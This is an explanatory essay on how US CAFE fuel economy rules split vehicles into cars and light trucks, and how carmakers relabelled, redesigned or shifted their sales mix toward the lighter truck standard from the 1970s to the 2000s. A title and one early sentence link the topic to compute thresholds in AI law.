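# Light-truck classification under US fuel economy rules, the rise of the SUV, and what it suggests for thresholds in AI law

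## How a fleet-average fuel economy standard works

Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards are US rules that set how many miles per gallon a manufacturer's new vehicles must average. Congress created the programme in 1975, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs it. NHTSA sorts vehicles into passenger cars and light trucks and holds the trucks to an easier standard. Light trucks, which include pickups, vans and most sport utility vehicles (SUVs), made up about a fifth of new vehicles in 1975 and make up about two thirds today. Many of them serve as family cars, as station wagons once did. People have long disputed how much of that change came from the rules and how much from cheap gasoline and changing tastes. The dispute has some bearing on artificial intelligence law, because legislators have started to use similar thresholds there, for instance by attaching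 duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

### Why Congress regulated the average

The oil embargo of late 1973 cut off roughly a third of US oil imports at a time when transport took two thirds of the country's oil. Those figures come from Allan Hoffman, in *The Origins of CAFE*, a first-hand account by a scientist who joined the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee in October 1974. His first job there was to find out how to ration gasoline. The Federal Energy Administration had gone as far as printing coupons, but rationing had no political future, and Hoffman and his colleagues turned to a simple identity:

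fuel used in a year = number of cars × miles driven per car × gallons burned per mile

Congress would not consider limiting the number of cars. Limiting the miles people drove meant raising the price of gasoline, which was the approach Hoffman preferred. In early 1975 he watched from the gallery as the House voted down a gasoline tax increase of 3.5 cents, then 3 cents, and so on in half-cent steps down to half a cent. The remaining option was to limit the gallons used per mile.

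Choosing a fuel economy standard over a gasoline tax meant that somebody had to specify which vehicles the standard covered and, once it differed between kinds of vehicle, define those kinds. Nobody seems to have dwelt on this at the time. A gasoline tax needs no such definitions because it applies equally to every gallon, whatever vehicle burns it.

The Energy Policy and Conservation Act, which became law in December 1975, required new passenger cars to improve from 12.9 miles per gallon (mpg) in 1974 to 27.5 mpg in 1985, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) in *Fuel economy standards have affected vehicle efficiency* (2012). Hoffman remembers the starting point as about 14 mpg. Carmakers fought the bill. Some witnesses who knew the industry answered that it would never do much to improve fuel economy on its own, because a big car cost little more to build than a small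 one and earned far more profit.

### Fleets, model years and categories

The Senate staff wanted to set a goal and leave the engineering to the companies. An average suits that purpose because no single vehicle has to reach 27.5 mpg. A maker can sell a sedan that falls short as long as it sells enough efficient ones to offset it.

The statute, the U.S. Code's *Automobile Fuel Economy* (2011), defines which vehicles are averaged and over what period. A model year is the manufacturer's annual production period that includes 1 January of that year, so production of 2000 models normally began during 1999. A fleet is all the vehicles that one manufacturer makes or imports in a model year. For compliance, though, regulators split the fleet into domestic cars, imported cars and light trucks, and average each group separately. The split between domestic and imported cars matters little here, so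 "car fleet" and "truck fleet" below mean the two groups that face different standards.

In *Sport Utility Vehicles, Mini-Vans, and Light Trucks* (2003), Brent Yacobucci of the Congressional Research Service gives two reasons for regulating light trucks separately from cars: in the 1970s they were mainly working vehicles for farms and businesses, and they were a small part of the market. Vehicles built for hauling are heavier and burn more fuel, so a single standard would have been either too lenient for sedans or very hard for pickups to meet. Congress therefore wrote the car standard into the law and left the Department of Transportation to define other classes and set their standards. Sources disagree somewhat on the size of the truck market. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Driving to 54.5 MPG* (2011) puts light trucks at a fifth of sales when the law passed, Yacobucci gives 19.9 percent for 1980,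 and the EIA gives a little under 10 percent for 1979. By any of these figures, trucks were a small enough share that an easier standard for them seemed likely to waste little fuel.

### The harmonic mean

The average in a CAFE standard is a harmonic mean. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which does the calculation, divides the number of vehicles in the category by a sum with one term for each model, namely the number made divided by that model's mpg:

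fleet average = total vehicles ÷ (n₁/mpg₁ + n₂/mpg₂ + …)

Under its current rule, EPA calculates average fuel economy separately for cars and trucks, to the nearest tenth of a mile per gallon (eCFR, *Calculation of average fuel economy*). It then makes some adjustments for particular technologies.

The formula uses the harmonic mean because it reflects how much fuel the vehicles burn over a given distance. If one vehicle gets 10 mpg and another gets 40, driving each 100 miles takes 10 gallons and 2.5 gallons. Together they travel 200 miles on 12.5 gallons, or 16 mpg. The harmonic mean is also 16 mpg, while the ordinary average is 25. The harmonic mean also gives more credit for improvements that save more fuel. Raising the first vehicle from 10 to 12 mpg saves 1.7 gallons per 100 miles, more than three times the saving from raising the second from 40 to 50.

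A harmonic mean never exceeds the ordinary average of the same numbers, so it is the stricter test. Hoffman advised the Senate side to accept the House bill's target of 27.5 mpg instead of its own 28 because the House's way of averaging was slightly tougher and would save more fuel. He does not name the two formulas, but they may have differed in this way, with the House using the harmonic mean.

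### Penalties and credits

For most of the programme's life a maker that missed a standard owed a civil penalty:

penalty = rate × shortfall in tenths of a mile per gallon × number of vehicles in the fleet

Congress set the rate at $5 per tenth, in the section on *Civil penalties* in the U.S. Code. Inflation adjustment took it to $5.50 in 1997, where it stayed for about two decades. NHTSA's *Civil Penalties* (2016) includes a worked case: a maker of a million light trucks that averages 19.7 mpg against a standard of 20.0 is three tenths short and owes $5.50 × 3 × 1,000,000, or $16.5 million. The last term counts every vehicle in the fleet, including those that beat the standard. (Congress cut the rate to zero in July 2025, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Clean Air Clean Cars* (2019, updated 2025) records.)

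In principle, a maker can either spend money on better engines or pay the penalty to the Treasury, whichever is cheaper. The drafters partly intended this. Hoffman recommended letting buyers of luxury cars cover the penalty, since little gasoline was at stake. The penalty was also low. Yacobucci reports that when the Department of Transportation raised the truck standard by 1.5 mpg in 2003, it estimated that compliance would cost $47 a vehicle. The penalty for missing the standard by that much would have been $82.50 a vehicle. Some carmakers thought compliance would cost considerably more than the estimate, and if they were right, paying the penalty would have been cheaper.

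Yet NHTSA reported in 2016 that few manufacturers had ever paid fines, and that the sums were generally low. One reason is that the large US companies seem to have treated the standard as a law they had to obey, not a fee they could choose to pay. At an oversight hearing soon after 1975, executives who had just called the targets unreachable each told a senator that their company would meet them. Large companies also risked large fines, since even a low rate adds up over millions of vehicles. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, cites an estimate that General Motors faced a fine of $400 million in the mid-1980s, a tenth of its 1985 profit. The threat of fines had some effect, but it ended with the government lowering the car standard to 26 mpg for 1986.

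A manufacturer that beats a standard earns one credit per vehicle for each tenth of a mile per gallon above it. Shortfalls are measured the same way, so one credit cancels one unit of shortfall. A manufacturer can apply credits to any of the three model years before the one in which it earned them, or carry them forward five years (three, before Congress amended the law in 2007). Around 2000, credits earned in one vehicle category could not be used in another, so a surplus on trucks could not offset a shortfall on cars. Congress later allowed limited transfers between a manufacturer's own fleets for credits earned after model year 2010, and it authorized NHTSA to let companies trade credits with each other. NHTSA's latest rule ends trading between manufacturers for credits earned from model year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* (2026).

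### One wagon, two labels

Around 2000 the standards were 27.5 mpg for cars and 20.7 mpg for light trucks, and the penalty was $5.50 per tenth. Suppose a maker sells 100,000 sedans at 30 mpg and 100,000 station wagons at 24 mpg, all of them cars in law, and has no credits. Its average is

200,000 ÷ (100,000/30 + 100,000/24) = 26.7 mpg

The fleet average is 0.8 mpg below the standard. The penalty is $5.50 per vehicle for each tenth of a mile per gallon, so for 200,000 vehicles it comes to $5.50 × 8 × 200,000, or $8.8 million. Divided among only the wagons, which cause the shortfall, that is $88 each.

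Congress intended the maker to respond by improving the wagon. If the wagon gets 25.4 mpg instead of 24, the car fleet averages 27.5 and the maker owes no penalty. Assuming for scale that each vehicle travels 12,000 miles a year, the 200,000 vehicles then burn 87.2 million gallons a year instead of 90 million. But if the improvement costs more than $88 a wagon and buyers will not pay extra for it, the maker does better to pay the penalty.

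Now suppose the wagon counts as a truck. The car fleet is all sedans and averages 30 mpg against a standard of 27.5. The truck fleet is all wagons and averages 24 mpg against a standard of 20.7, so both fleets pass. The manufacturer no longer owes the $8.8 million penalty, though it makes the same vehicles and they burn the same 90 million gallons. This is relabelling, which means placing an unchanged product in a more lightly regulated category.

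The maker even earns a surplus of 2.5 million credits on cars and 3.3 million on trucks. Relabelling can then increase fuel use, because the maker could let its sedans fall to 27.5 mpg and its wagons to 20.7 and still owe nothing. The two fleets would then burn about 13 percent more fuel than before.

Usually a maker cannot choose the label, since a vehicle has to meet legal criteria for a truck, such as off-road features or a flat cargo floor. The maker may instead change the vehicle until it meets them. Say the engineers raise the wagon, add four-wheel drive and rework the load area, and the extra weight lowers its fuel economy to 22.5 mpg. It now qualifies as a truck and easily exceeds the 20.7 mpg truck standard, so the maker avoids the penalty even though the vehicle uses more fuel. Redesign to qualify means changing a product's features so that it meets the definition of a more lightly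 regulated category.

The third route is a sales-mix shift, in which the maker uses pricing, advertising or new models to sell more of the products that already fall in the lightly regulated category. No existing vehicle or label changes. Suppose the maker already sells an SUV that counts as a truck and gets 21 mpg. It raises the price of the wagon and advertises the SUV, and 43,000 wagon buyers switch. The remaining cars average 27.5 mpg, and the SUVs meet the truck standard.

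| What the maker does | Car fleet (mpg) | Truck fleet (mpg) | Penalty | Fuel per year (million gallons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.7 | none | $8.8 million | 90.0 |
| Improves the wagon to 25.4 mpg | 27.5 | none | 0 | 87.2 |
| Relabels the wagon | 30.0 | 24.0 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Redesigns the wagon to qualify, at 22.5 mpg | 30.0 | 22.5 | 0 | 93.3 |
| Moves 43,000 buyers to a 21 mpg SUV | 27.5 | 21.0 | 0 | 93.1 |

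The figures for the redesigned wagon and the SUV are invented, and a clever redesign might not increase fuel use at all. Whatever the figures, relabelling by itself changes only the paperwork, while redesign and sales-mix shifts change what companies build or what people buy. A study that finds "gaming" of the truck category has therefore not yet shown any effect on the vehicles on the road or the fuel they use. To do that, it has to establish which of the three took place and what the maker would have done otherwise. If the maker would have paid the $8.8 million, relabelling costs the Treasury that sum, but fuel use does not change. If the maker would have improved the wagon, relabelling adds 2.8 million gallons a year to the country's fuel use.

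All three responses exploit a notch, a point at which a small change in a product causes a jump in its legal burden. The large notch is at the border between cars and trucks; within each category, every further tenth of a mile per gallon of shortfall adds just $5.50 per vehicle to the penalty. Suppose a maker's only product gets 20 mpg. If it counts as a car, it falls 7.5 mpg short of the standard and the penalty is $412.50 per vehicle. If it counts as a truck, it falls 0.7 mpg short and the penalty is $38.50. A feature that changes its classification from car to truck, perhaps a seat that folds flat, therefore saves the maker $374 per vehicle, as much as a 6.8 mpg improvement would.

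The wagon is a relevant example. In its proposal to rewrite the categories, NHTSA (2025) wrote that separate standards had led manufacturers to almost eliminate station wagons in favour of minivans and crossovers, which are SUV-shaped vehicles built on a car's structure. This is a striking admission from the agency that runs the programme, but it also helps the agency argue for changing the rules. NHTSA does not distinguish between the three responses.

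Relabelling, redesign and sales-mix shifts happen at different speeds, which can help an investigator tell them apart. Relabelling can happen as soon as the regulator accepts the new label. Redesign is slow because makers often fix their designs years ahead, as NHTSA noted in 2016 when it delayed a higher penalty rate until model year 2019. Production volumes are easier to change. In the same decision, the agency thought some makers might still alter how many of each model they built, even with the designs settled. Sales-mix shifts are the hardest of the three to attribute to the rules, because buyers who chose an SUV because of a discount can't be told apart in the sales figures from those who wanted one anyway.

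## 1975 to 1979: the law separates cars from trucks

Congress wrote a short definition into the 1975 act for deciding whether a maker can count a wagon as a truck, and told the Department of Transportation to work out the rest. NHTSA did so in July 1977, in a rule whose main parts lasted almost fifty years.

### The definition in the statute

The statute defines trucks only by exclusion. In the U.S. Code, a non-passenger automobile is any automobile that is neither a passenger automobile nor a "work truck", a heavier class that Congress added in 2007. The classification therefore depends on the definition of "passenger automobile", which has a main clause and an exception.

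The main clause covers an automobile that the Secretary of Transportation decides "is manufactured primarily for transporting not more than 10 individuals". The word "manufactured" refers to how the maker designed the vehicle, so a pickup that only ever carries its driver is still a truck. "Primarily" means that carrying people must be compared with some other purpose, but the statute doesn't say how. The limit of ten keeps minibuses out of the car category.

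The exception removes some vehicles from the car category even if their makers built them mainly to carry people. It applies to an automobile capable of off-highway operation that meets both of these conditions:

- it has a significant feature, other than four-wheel drive, designed for off-highway operation;
- it has four-wheel drive, or a gross vehicle weight rating (GVWR) above 6,000 pounds.

GVWR is the maximum loaded weight that the manufacturer assigns to a vehicle. A GVWR above 6,000 pounds or four-wheel drive satisfies only the second condition, so an ordinary sedan with either feature is still legally a car.

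The exception fits poorly with the usual reason for treating trucks separately, which was that farms and businesses needed them for hauling. The exception makes no difference to a pickup with an open bed, because it is not built mainly for passengers. It matters for vehicles that are built mainly for passengers but can also be driven off-road, whether or not their owners ever do so. NHTSA's safety rules class such vehicles as "multipurpose passenger vehicles." An NHTSA interpretation letter quotes the definition: a vehicle that carries ten people or fewer and has either a truck chassis or special features for occasional off-road use. Safety law therefore treats a Jeep as a type of passenger vehicle, even though it counts as a truck for fuel economy.

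### How "primarily" came to mean "chiefly"

In its 2025 proposal to rewrite the categories, NHTSA recounts how it interpreted the word "primarily" in the main clause in 1977. The word could have meant "substantially", but carrying people is a substantial function of almost every vehicle, including pickups, so nearly everything would have been a car. Because Congress had clearly intended some vehicles to count as trucks, NHTSA read the word as "chiefly". It concluded that Congress wanted the car category to hold only what people traditionally regarded as passenger cars.

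This is a good argument against "substantially", but it leaves open how to tell what a vehicle is chiefly for. Asking manufacturers would not have helped much, because they stood to gain from one of the answers. NHTSA instead looked at physical design and gave three examples of features that could mark a vehicle as a truck, alone or in combination: an open cargo bed, heavy-duty suspension, and more space for cargo than for passengers.

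The rule then listed five functional criteria. A vehicle counted as a light truck if it met any one of them:

1. It carries more than ten people.
2. It provides temporary living quarters, as a motor home does.
3. It carries property on an open bed.
4. It has more cargo-carrying volume than passenger-carrying volume.
5. Its seats come out, by means the manufacturer installed for that purpose or with simple tools, and leave a flat floor from the forwardmost seat mounting to the rear of the interior.

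An inspector can check all of these features without knowing anything about the buyer. That makes the rule much easier to apply than judging a vehicle's general purpose would be, but the result may not match the word "chiefly". A vehicle might carry people every day and still qualify as a light truck because of one feature that nobody uses.

The fifth criterion covered passenger vans, which had windows and rows of seats. NHTSA explained in 1977 that removable seats alone did not make these vans trucks. But they also had the same chassis, springs and suspension as cargo vans, so NHTSA decided to treat the two alike. This was reasonable as engineering, because vehicles with the same underlying structure face similar limits on fuel economy, and a maker could hardly improve one without redesigning the other.

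The criterion itself, however, mentions only the seats and the floor. It does not require a truck chassis, and heavy-duty suspension, one of NHTSA's own examples, is not among the five criteria. This made little difference in the late 1970s because the vehicles that met the fifth criterion were derivatives of cargo vans, as NHTSA wrote in 2025, and a buyer could have ordered the cargo version instead. Removable seats were a good sign of a cargo van underneath until the 1980s, when manufacturers built minivans with removable seats on other structures.

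Writing the shared chassis into the rule would have helped NHTSA prevent this, though perhaps not for long. A maker could have offered a cargo version of its family van and pointed to the parts the two shared. NHTSA would then have had to decide which version came first, or how many cargo vans a company had to sell before the passenger version counted as a derivative. Still, offering a cargo version would have cost a maker more than removable seats did.

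### The off-highway test

For the exception, NHTSA had to identify a "significant feature" designed for off-highway operation, and it chose high ground clearance. Under the rule as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a vehicle has high ground clearance if it meets the minimum values for at least four of five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it measures | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Approach angle | The steepest slope the front tyres can meet before the front of the body touches it | 28 degrees |
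| Breakover angle | The sharpest ridge the vehicle can straddle without touching it between the wheels | 14 degrees |
| Departure angle | The steepest slope the vehicle can leave without scraping its rear end | 20 degrees |
| Running clearance | Height of the lowest point of the body and other parts that the springs support | 20 cm |
| Axle clearance | Height of the lowest point of the axle differential, the gear housing between the driven wheels | 18 cm |

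The test applies to a vehicle at curb weight, without passengers or cargo, on a level surface with its tyres at the recommended pressure. A loaded vehicle sits lower, so a model that just passes may fall below the limits when carrying passengers or cargo.

NHTSA set the values by comparing the ground clearance of vehicles that people used only on highways with that of vehicles they also used off them. Ford and International Harvester, which both sold off-road vehicles, commented that the five measurements would separate the two groups adequately. They were probably right about the vehicles then on sale. But a comparison of existing vehicles can't establish what a vehicle needs to cross rough ground, or ensure that the two groups will stay distinct once there is a reason to move from one to the other. The agency promised to start a new rulemaking if it ever needed additional criteria.

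The five dimensions also overlap, which makes "four out of five" less demanding than it sounds. Breakover angle depends largely on running clearance and on the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles. If no part of the underside is lower than *h* and the wheelbase is *L*, then

breakover angle ≥ 2 × arctan(2*h* ÷ *L*), approximately

A vehicle with 20 cm of clearance and a wheelbase of 2.7 metres has a breakover angle of about 17 degrees. A vehicle that meets the running clearance minimum therefore also meets the breakover minimum, unless its wheelbase is longer than about 3.25 metres, and few family vehicles have a wheelbase that long.

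Raising the body often meets the axle-clearance minimum too. As NHTSA explained in 2025, that minimum mainly restricts vehicles with a solid axle, whose differential has to sit in line with the centres of the wheels. Independent suspension lets engineers place the differential higher, which leaves running clearance as effectively the only vertical limit. A maker that uses independent suspension and raises the body to 20 cm has usually met three of the five minimums with one change. It then needs either the approach angle or the departure angle, and the departure angle has the lower threshold. Jeeps of the 1970s had solid axles, so for them axle clearance was more of a separate requirement.

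NHTSA could instead have defined the category by resemblance. Fuel economy regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) define a "four-wheel-drive general utility vehicle" this way, by its likeness to a 1977 Jeep CJ-5 or CJ-7. A company would struggle to pass off a raised station wagon as a CJ-5. But it would also have trouble knowing in advance how close a new design had to come, and much would depend on the official who judged the likeness. Numerical limits spare honest manufacturers that uncertainty, but they also let every manufacturer work out exactly how little it has to change to qualify.

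### A wagon, a van and a Jeep

A large station wagon from 1977 counts as a car because it meets none of the five functional criteria and does not qualify for the off-highway exception. It carries fewer than eleven people, has no open bed or living quarters, and has less room for luggage behind the seats than for passengers. Its rear seat folds down, but the 1977 criterion required removable seats. If the wagon is very heavy, its GVWR may exceed 6,000 pounds and meet one condition of the off-highway exception, but it sits too low and its body extends too far beyond the wheels to pass the clearance test. EPA's fuel economy label classes in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also place station wagons among passenger automobiles and vans outside that category.

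A passenger van with eight seats might do the same school run. It also carries fewer than eleven people, and with the seats in place it may have more passenger space than cargo space. But it is a truck under the fifth criterion, because the owner can remove the seats with a wrench to leave a flat floor, even if no owner ever does. A version with twelve seats would also qualify under the first criterion, because it carries more than ten people.

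The Jeep qualifies as a truck under the off-highway criteria. Suppose it fails the functional criteria because its four seats do not come out and it has little cargo space. It is still a truck because it meets both off-highway conditions: it has four-wheel drive, and its short, high body passes all five clearance measurements. If the maker fits a low front bumper that reduces the approach angle to 15 degrees, the Jeep fails that measurement but still qualifies, since it needs to pass only four of the five. The rule does not limit how badly it may fail the fifth.

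Without four-wheel drive, the Jeep would be a car if its GVWR were below 6,000 pounds, however high it sat. It would be lighter and would normally burn less fuel, yet it would face the stricter standard. From the start, then, the rule allowed makers to redesign vehicles to qualify as trucks. A maker could add four-wheel drive to a high-riding two-wheel-drive car, which would then use more fuel but face the easier standard.

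### The first standards

The first car standard was 18 mpg, for model year 1978, according to the Miami Herald's *Everything Is An SUV Today Because of This Fuel Economy Loophole*. Congress had written the eventual target of 27.5 mpg into the law. Until 2007, the U.S. Code let the Secretary amend the target, but any amendment above 27.5 or below 26.0 mpg had to go to Congress.

The statute set no such number for trucks. According to NHTSA's *Fuel economy standards*, Congress told the Secretary to consider either one standard for the whole light truck fleet or separate standards for classes within it, and to set them at least 18 months before the model year began. The first truck standards applied to model year 1979, a year after the first car standard. They were 17.2 mpg, with 15.8 mpg for four-wheel-drive utility vehicles.

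These standards covered only trucks with a GVWR of up to 6,000 pounds, so in model year 1979 a pickup rated at 6,010 pounds had no fuel economy standard and did not count towards its maker's average. The limit was another notch, and a fairly easy one for manufacturers to cross, because they assign the rating themselves. It applied for only one year, as NHTSA raised it to 8,500 pounds for model year 1980.

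The gap between the car and truck standards was small at first. The car standard for 1979 was 19 mpg, 1.8 mpg above the main truck standard. At a penalty of $5 per tenth of an mpg, the difference was worth at most $90 a vehicle to a company that was missing the car standard. Around 2000 it was worth $374. NHTSA wrote its definitions before the first truck standard took effect, when much less money depended on them than it did later. The agency knew that the car standard would rise steeply by 1985, but nobody could know how far the truck standard would follow, because that was for the agency to decide.

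Congress used the distinction between cars and trucks again in the gas guzzler tax of 1978, which buyers of inefficient cars ultimately pay. The tax does not apply to vehicles classified as non-passenger automobiles. Under the current schedule, a car that gets 19 mpg incurs a tax of $2,100, and one that gets less than 12.5 mpg incurs $7,700, while a truck with the same fuel economy incurs nothing. These amounts are much larger than the CAFE penalties. The tax also applies to each vehicle separately, so a maker cannot offset an inefficient model with efficient ones.

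### Why trucks got easier treatment

The legislative record supports a milder version of the common claim that the truck category is a loophole Detroit lobbied for. Some evidence supports the full claim, but most of it comes from accounts written decades later.

Congress planned to regulate trucks. The bill print in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *S622 Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (1975) provides for standards for classes of automobiles "which are not passenger automobiles", with the same penalty as for cars, $5 per tenth of a mile per gallon. From the beginning, it kept car and truck credits separate. But the drafters gave trucks less attention. Another copy, the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Energy Policy and Conservation Act*, gives the full formula for a maker's car average but leaves the truck average to EPA's rules.

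As for motive, the House report of 1975 recognized the industry's central role in the economy and warned against "imposing impossible burdens" on carmakers or unduly limiting consumers' choice of vehicle capacity and performance. NHTSA was preparing to loosen the standards when it quoted this passage in *Resetting the Corporate Average Fuel Economy Program* (2025). The passage concerns the industry as a whole and does not mention trucks, though it would be a natural reason to go easy on pickups. It is at least consistent with Yacobucci's explanation, which is farm and business use and a small market share.

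The later accounts put more weight on lobbying. Giberson, in *Congress Didn't Intend to Create Suvs*, quotes *Two Billion Cars*, in which Daniel Sperling and Deborah Gordon write that Detroit lobbied to exempt light trucks from the fuel economy, safety and emission standards that Congress was designing, and that the loophole became law. The companies may have asked for an exemption, but on fuel economy they mostly got a separate standard, which an agency would set. The exceptions were 1978, when light trucks had no standard, and 1979, when the standard left out heavier trucks. The complaint is better supported on safety. Congress's audit office (GAO, 1978) found that car safety had noticeably improved since the first federal standards of 1967 and that light truck safety had not, though this does not establish who was responsible.

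IRE (2022), an association of investigative journalists, summarises a *New York Times* report from when the Dodge Durango was new. The report attributed the lower truck standards to the combined lobbying power of dealers and manufacturers. This claim covers several sets of rules over many years, and it is hard to connect to any particular clause of the 1975 act.

The most specific evidence concerns American Motors, the smallest of the big US carmakers, which had bought Jeep in 1970. Its former chairman, Gerald Meyers, told Keith Bradsher, the journalist who published the SUV book *High and Mighty* in 2002, that the company had made sure Jeeps counted as trucks and that "we lobbied like hell". Meyers had little reason to invent this, though he may have exaggerated his own part. He did not name the law or the year in the quotation. The Miami Herald includes it in an account of the Jeep Cherokee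 launched in 1984, but by then the off-highway exception was almost a decade old and the clearance test had been in force for several years. If Meyers meant fuel economy classification, the lobbying that mattered most must have come earlier.

If lobbying for Jeeps did affect the statute, it most likely did so through the off-highway exception. Farmers and tradesmen did not need that clause to keep their pickups classified as trucks, and American Motors had an obvious use for it. This is an inference from who benefited, and Congress may have had its own reasons for sparing off-road vehicles. Giberson makes a separate objection to Sperling and Gordon, that they give Congress too much credit for the SUV and neglect rising incomes and changing gasoline prices. He could be right even if Meyers's account is entirely accurate, because classifying Jeeps as trucks did not by itself make people want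 to buy them.

American Motors soon planned to go beyond Jeeps. Hagerty's *How the AMC Eagle blazed a trail through a giant government loophole* describes a 1977 proposal for what became the Eagle, a raised, four-wheel-drive vehicle with almost the same body panels as the company's Concord car. NHTSA issued its rule that same year.

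## 1980 to 2005: minivans and SUVs enter the truck category

American Motors introduced the Eagle for model year 1980, when Americans bought about 2.2 million light trucks a year. By 2001 they bought 8.7 million, according to Yacobucci, and trucks made up more than half of the new-vehicle market. SUV sales alone reached 4.0 million that year, nearly twice the whole truck market of 1980. Few of these vehicles were raised cars like the Eagle. Some counted as trucks because of a removable seat or an extra inch of ground clearance, but many would have been trucks under almost any definition.

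### The minivan and the station wagon

Around 1980 Chrysler was planning a compact family van and asked NHTSA to revise the definition of a light truck to ensure that such vans would qualify. NHTSA replied in its December 1980 rule setting truck standards for 1983 to 1985 that large passenger vans already counted as trucks under the existing definition, because their owners could readily remove the rear seats to leave a flat cargo floor. NHTSA's *Reforming the Automobile Fuel Economy Standards Program* (2003), a notice asking for comments on possible changes, recounts the exchange and says the decision probably helped create the minivan market.

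The Dodge Caravan and Plymouth Voyager followed for model year 1984. According to Curbside Classic's *1990 Plymouth Grand Voyager LE*, Chrysler based them on the platform of its K-cars, a line of compact sedans and wagons, and reused many K-car parts. Sperling and Gordon, whom Giberson quotes, describe Chrysler's minivan as "built on a truck platform", which seems to be wrong. The van was several inches shorter than the K-car wagon but nearly a foot taller. It had no transmission hump, so its floor was flat, and with the rear seats out it had almost twice the wagon's interior volume. It therefore easily met the flat-floor criterion, although its structure came from a car rather than a cargo van.

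"Sales-mix shift" probably describes the minivan best, because Chrysler introduced a new model in the truck category and sold a great many. It is not a clear case of redesign to qualify. A flat floor and removable seats are useful in a family van regardless of the law, and Chrysler's request for a new definition suggests that it had the vehicle in mind before it was sure how it would be classified. But the answer came about three years before the launch, early enough for Chrysler to make sure the seats were removable.

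Classifying a vehicle as a truck could save its maker money. DieselNet's *USA*, a table of past standards, gives 27.0 mpg for cars and 20.0 for trucks in 1984. At the penalty of $5 per tenth of a mile per gallon, the gap came to $350 a vehicle for a company that would otherwise miss the car standard. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Analysis for Model Years 1983-85 Light Truck Fuel Economy Standards* (1980) assumed that every maker except Chrysler would meet the 1982 truck standards. It projected Chrysler's four-wheel-drive trucks at 15.3 mpg against a standard of 16.0. From 1983 a maker could choose to average all its trucks together, so a van built from car parts could offset less efficient pickups.

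Manufacturers classified their own vehicles and did not need permission to call them trucks. In a February 1989 letter to Ford, NHTSA explained that it did not "approve" classifications but would give an opinion if asked. Ford had asked in confidence about a future model whose second row of seats came out with quick-release levers and whose third row came out with simple tools, leaving a flat floor. NHTSA agreed that it would be a truck and said the vehicle's other features "need not be discussed". In another letter, NHTSA found that a van with an air duct on the floor was a truck because the duct did not run under the removable seats.

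Families who bought minivans had often driven station wagons. Sperling and Gordon call the minivan a new version of the wagon that was cheaper to make and buy because it faced less strict rules. In March 2000 NHTSA confirmed that a wagon's folding seats did not meet the flat-floor criterion, partly because in 1977 only wagons built on a car chassis had such seats. Manufacturers therefore had to include wagons in their car average, which had to meet 27.5 mpg, unless the wagons qualified as trucks some other way. NHTSA noted that the two-wheel-drive version of one Volvo wagon counted as a car and the four-wheel-drive version as a truck.

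By the end of 2003, Chrysler expected its new wagon, the 2005 Dodge Magnum, to qualify as a truck because its seats folded flat, according to WardsAuto's *Magnum Classified As Truck* (2003). This is hard to reconcile with the letter of 2000, but NHTSA had become less certain by then. In its December 2003 notice, it wrote that it might not matter whether seats folded or came out.

The rules put the wagon at a disadvantage. But the minivan was also roomier than a wagon of similar length and would have taken buyers from wagons even under equal standards.

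### The Cherokee and the Explorer

The 1984 Jeep Cherokee met the off-highway test, at least when the buyer ordered four-wheel drive. American Motors called it the "SportWagon" during development and gave it a unibody, in which the body carries the load, as in most cars. The Miami Herald, drawing on Bradsher's book, reports that the company promoted the Cherokee to city buyers, though its executives and engineers knew these buyers would never use the vehicle's full abilities. The Cherokee is an example of a sales-mix shift, because American Motors built a Jeep that suited families. Jeeps already counted as trucks, so nobody relabelled anything, and nothing suggests that the company altered the design to pass the test.

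Four-wheel drive was optional, however, and a Cherokee without it counted as a truck only if its GVWR was above 6,000 pounds or it met one of the functional criteria, such as the flat floor. Many small SUVs seem to have qualified through the functional criteria. When NHTSA considered replacing those criteria with a minimum interior volume, it found that small two-wheel-drive SUVs were the main trucks that might be reclassified as cars, so evidently they had not qualified because they could drive off-road.

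Ford launched the Explorer in 1990, as a 1991 model, on the frame of its Ranger pickup. With four-wheel drive and a truck's ground clearance, it could qualify as a truck under the off-highway test. For the two-wheel-drive version, Ford faced the same choice as Jeep did with the Cherokee. The Explorer is the period's clearest example of a shift in sales mix. A rule that admitted only vehicles on truck frames would have excluded the minivan and the Cherokee but not the Explorer. To constrain the Explorer, NHTSA would have needed a rule about how people used their vehicles, or a truck standard close to the car standard. Yacobucci reports that by 1999 SUVs made up 23.1 percent of the new-vehicle market, and minivans 5.8 percent.

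### The PT Cruiser and the Outback

Chrysler based the PT Cruiser, introduced around 2000, on the Neon, a small sedan. *Consumer Reports* (2004) explained that the company got it into the truck category by giving it rear seats that came out easily and left more room for cargo than for passengers. The convertible version had fixed seats, so it could not qualify that way. Removable seats are a small change, but Chrysler built them in from the start, so this counts as redesigning a car to qualify rather than relabelling it.

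The PT Cruiser itself had little need for the easier truck standard. Its EPA rating was 22 mpg, but EPA ratings are lower than the test results used for CAFE, by about 20 percent according to the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE), an advocacy group. That would put the PT Cruiser at roughly 27 mpg for CAFE, just below the car standard and far above the truck standard of 20.7 mpg.

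Its value to Chrysler lay in the truck average. NHTSA's figures for model year 2002 put the company, by then DaimlerChrysler, at 20.4 mpg for all its trucks and 16.9 for its heaviest ones. One PT Cruiser at 27 mpg and one heavy truck at 16.9 average

2 ÷ (1/27 + 1/16.9) = 20.8 mpg

which just meets the standard. Each PT Cruiser could therefore cover for one of the company's heaviest trucks. A study that looked only at the PT Cruiser would find a small, fairly efficient vehicle and almost no harm. If there was harm, it came from the big trucks that Chrysler could sell without paying a penalty or improving them.

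Subaru's Outback is the best-documented redesign. In *To Avoid Fuel Limits, Subaru Is Turning a Sedan Into a Truck*, published in the *New York Times* on 13 January, Hakim (2004) reported that Subaru was changing the 2005 Outback sedan and wagon to meet the truck specifications. The lowest Outback had 7.3 inches (18.5 cm) of ground clearance, below the legal minimum of 20 cm for trucks. Hakim wrote that Subaru would raise the clearance to as much as 8.7 inches (22 cm) and move the rear bumper. A Reuters report summarised by Just Auto gave the increase as 1.1 inches.

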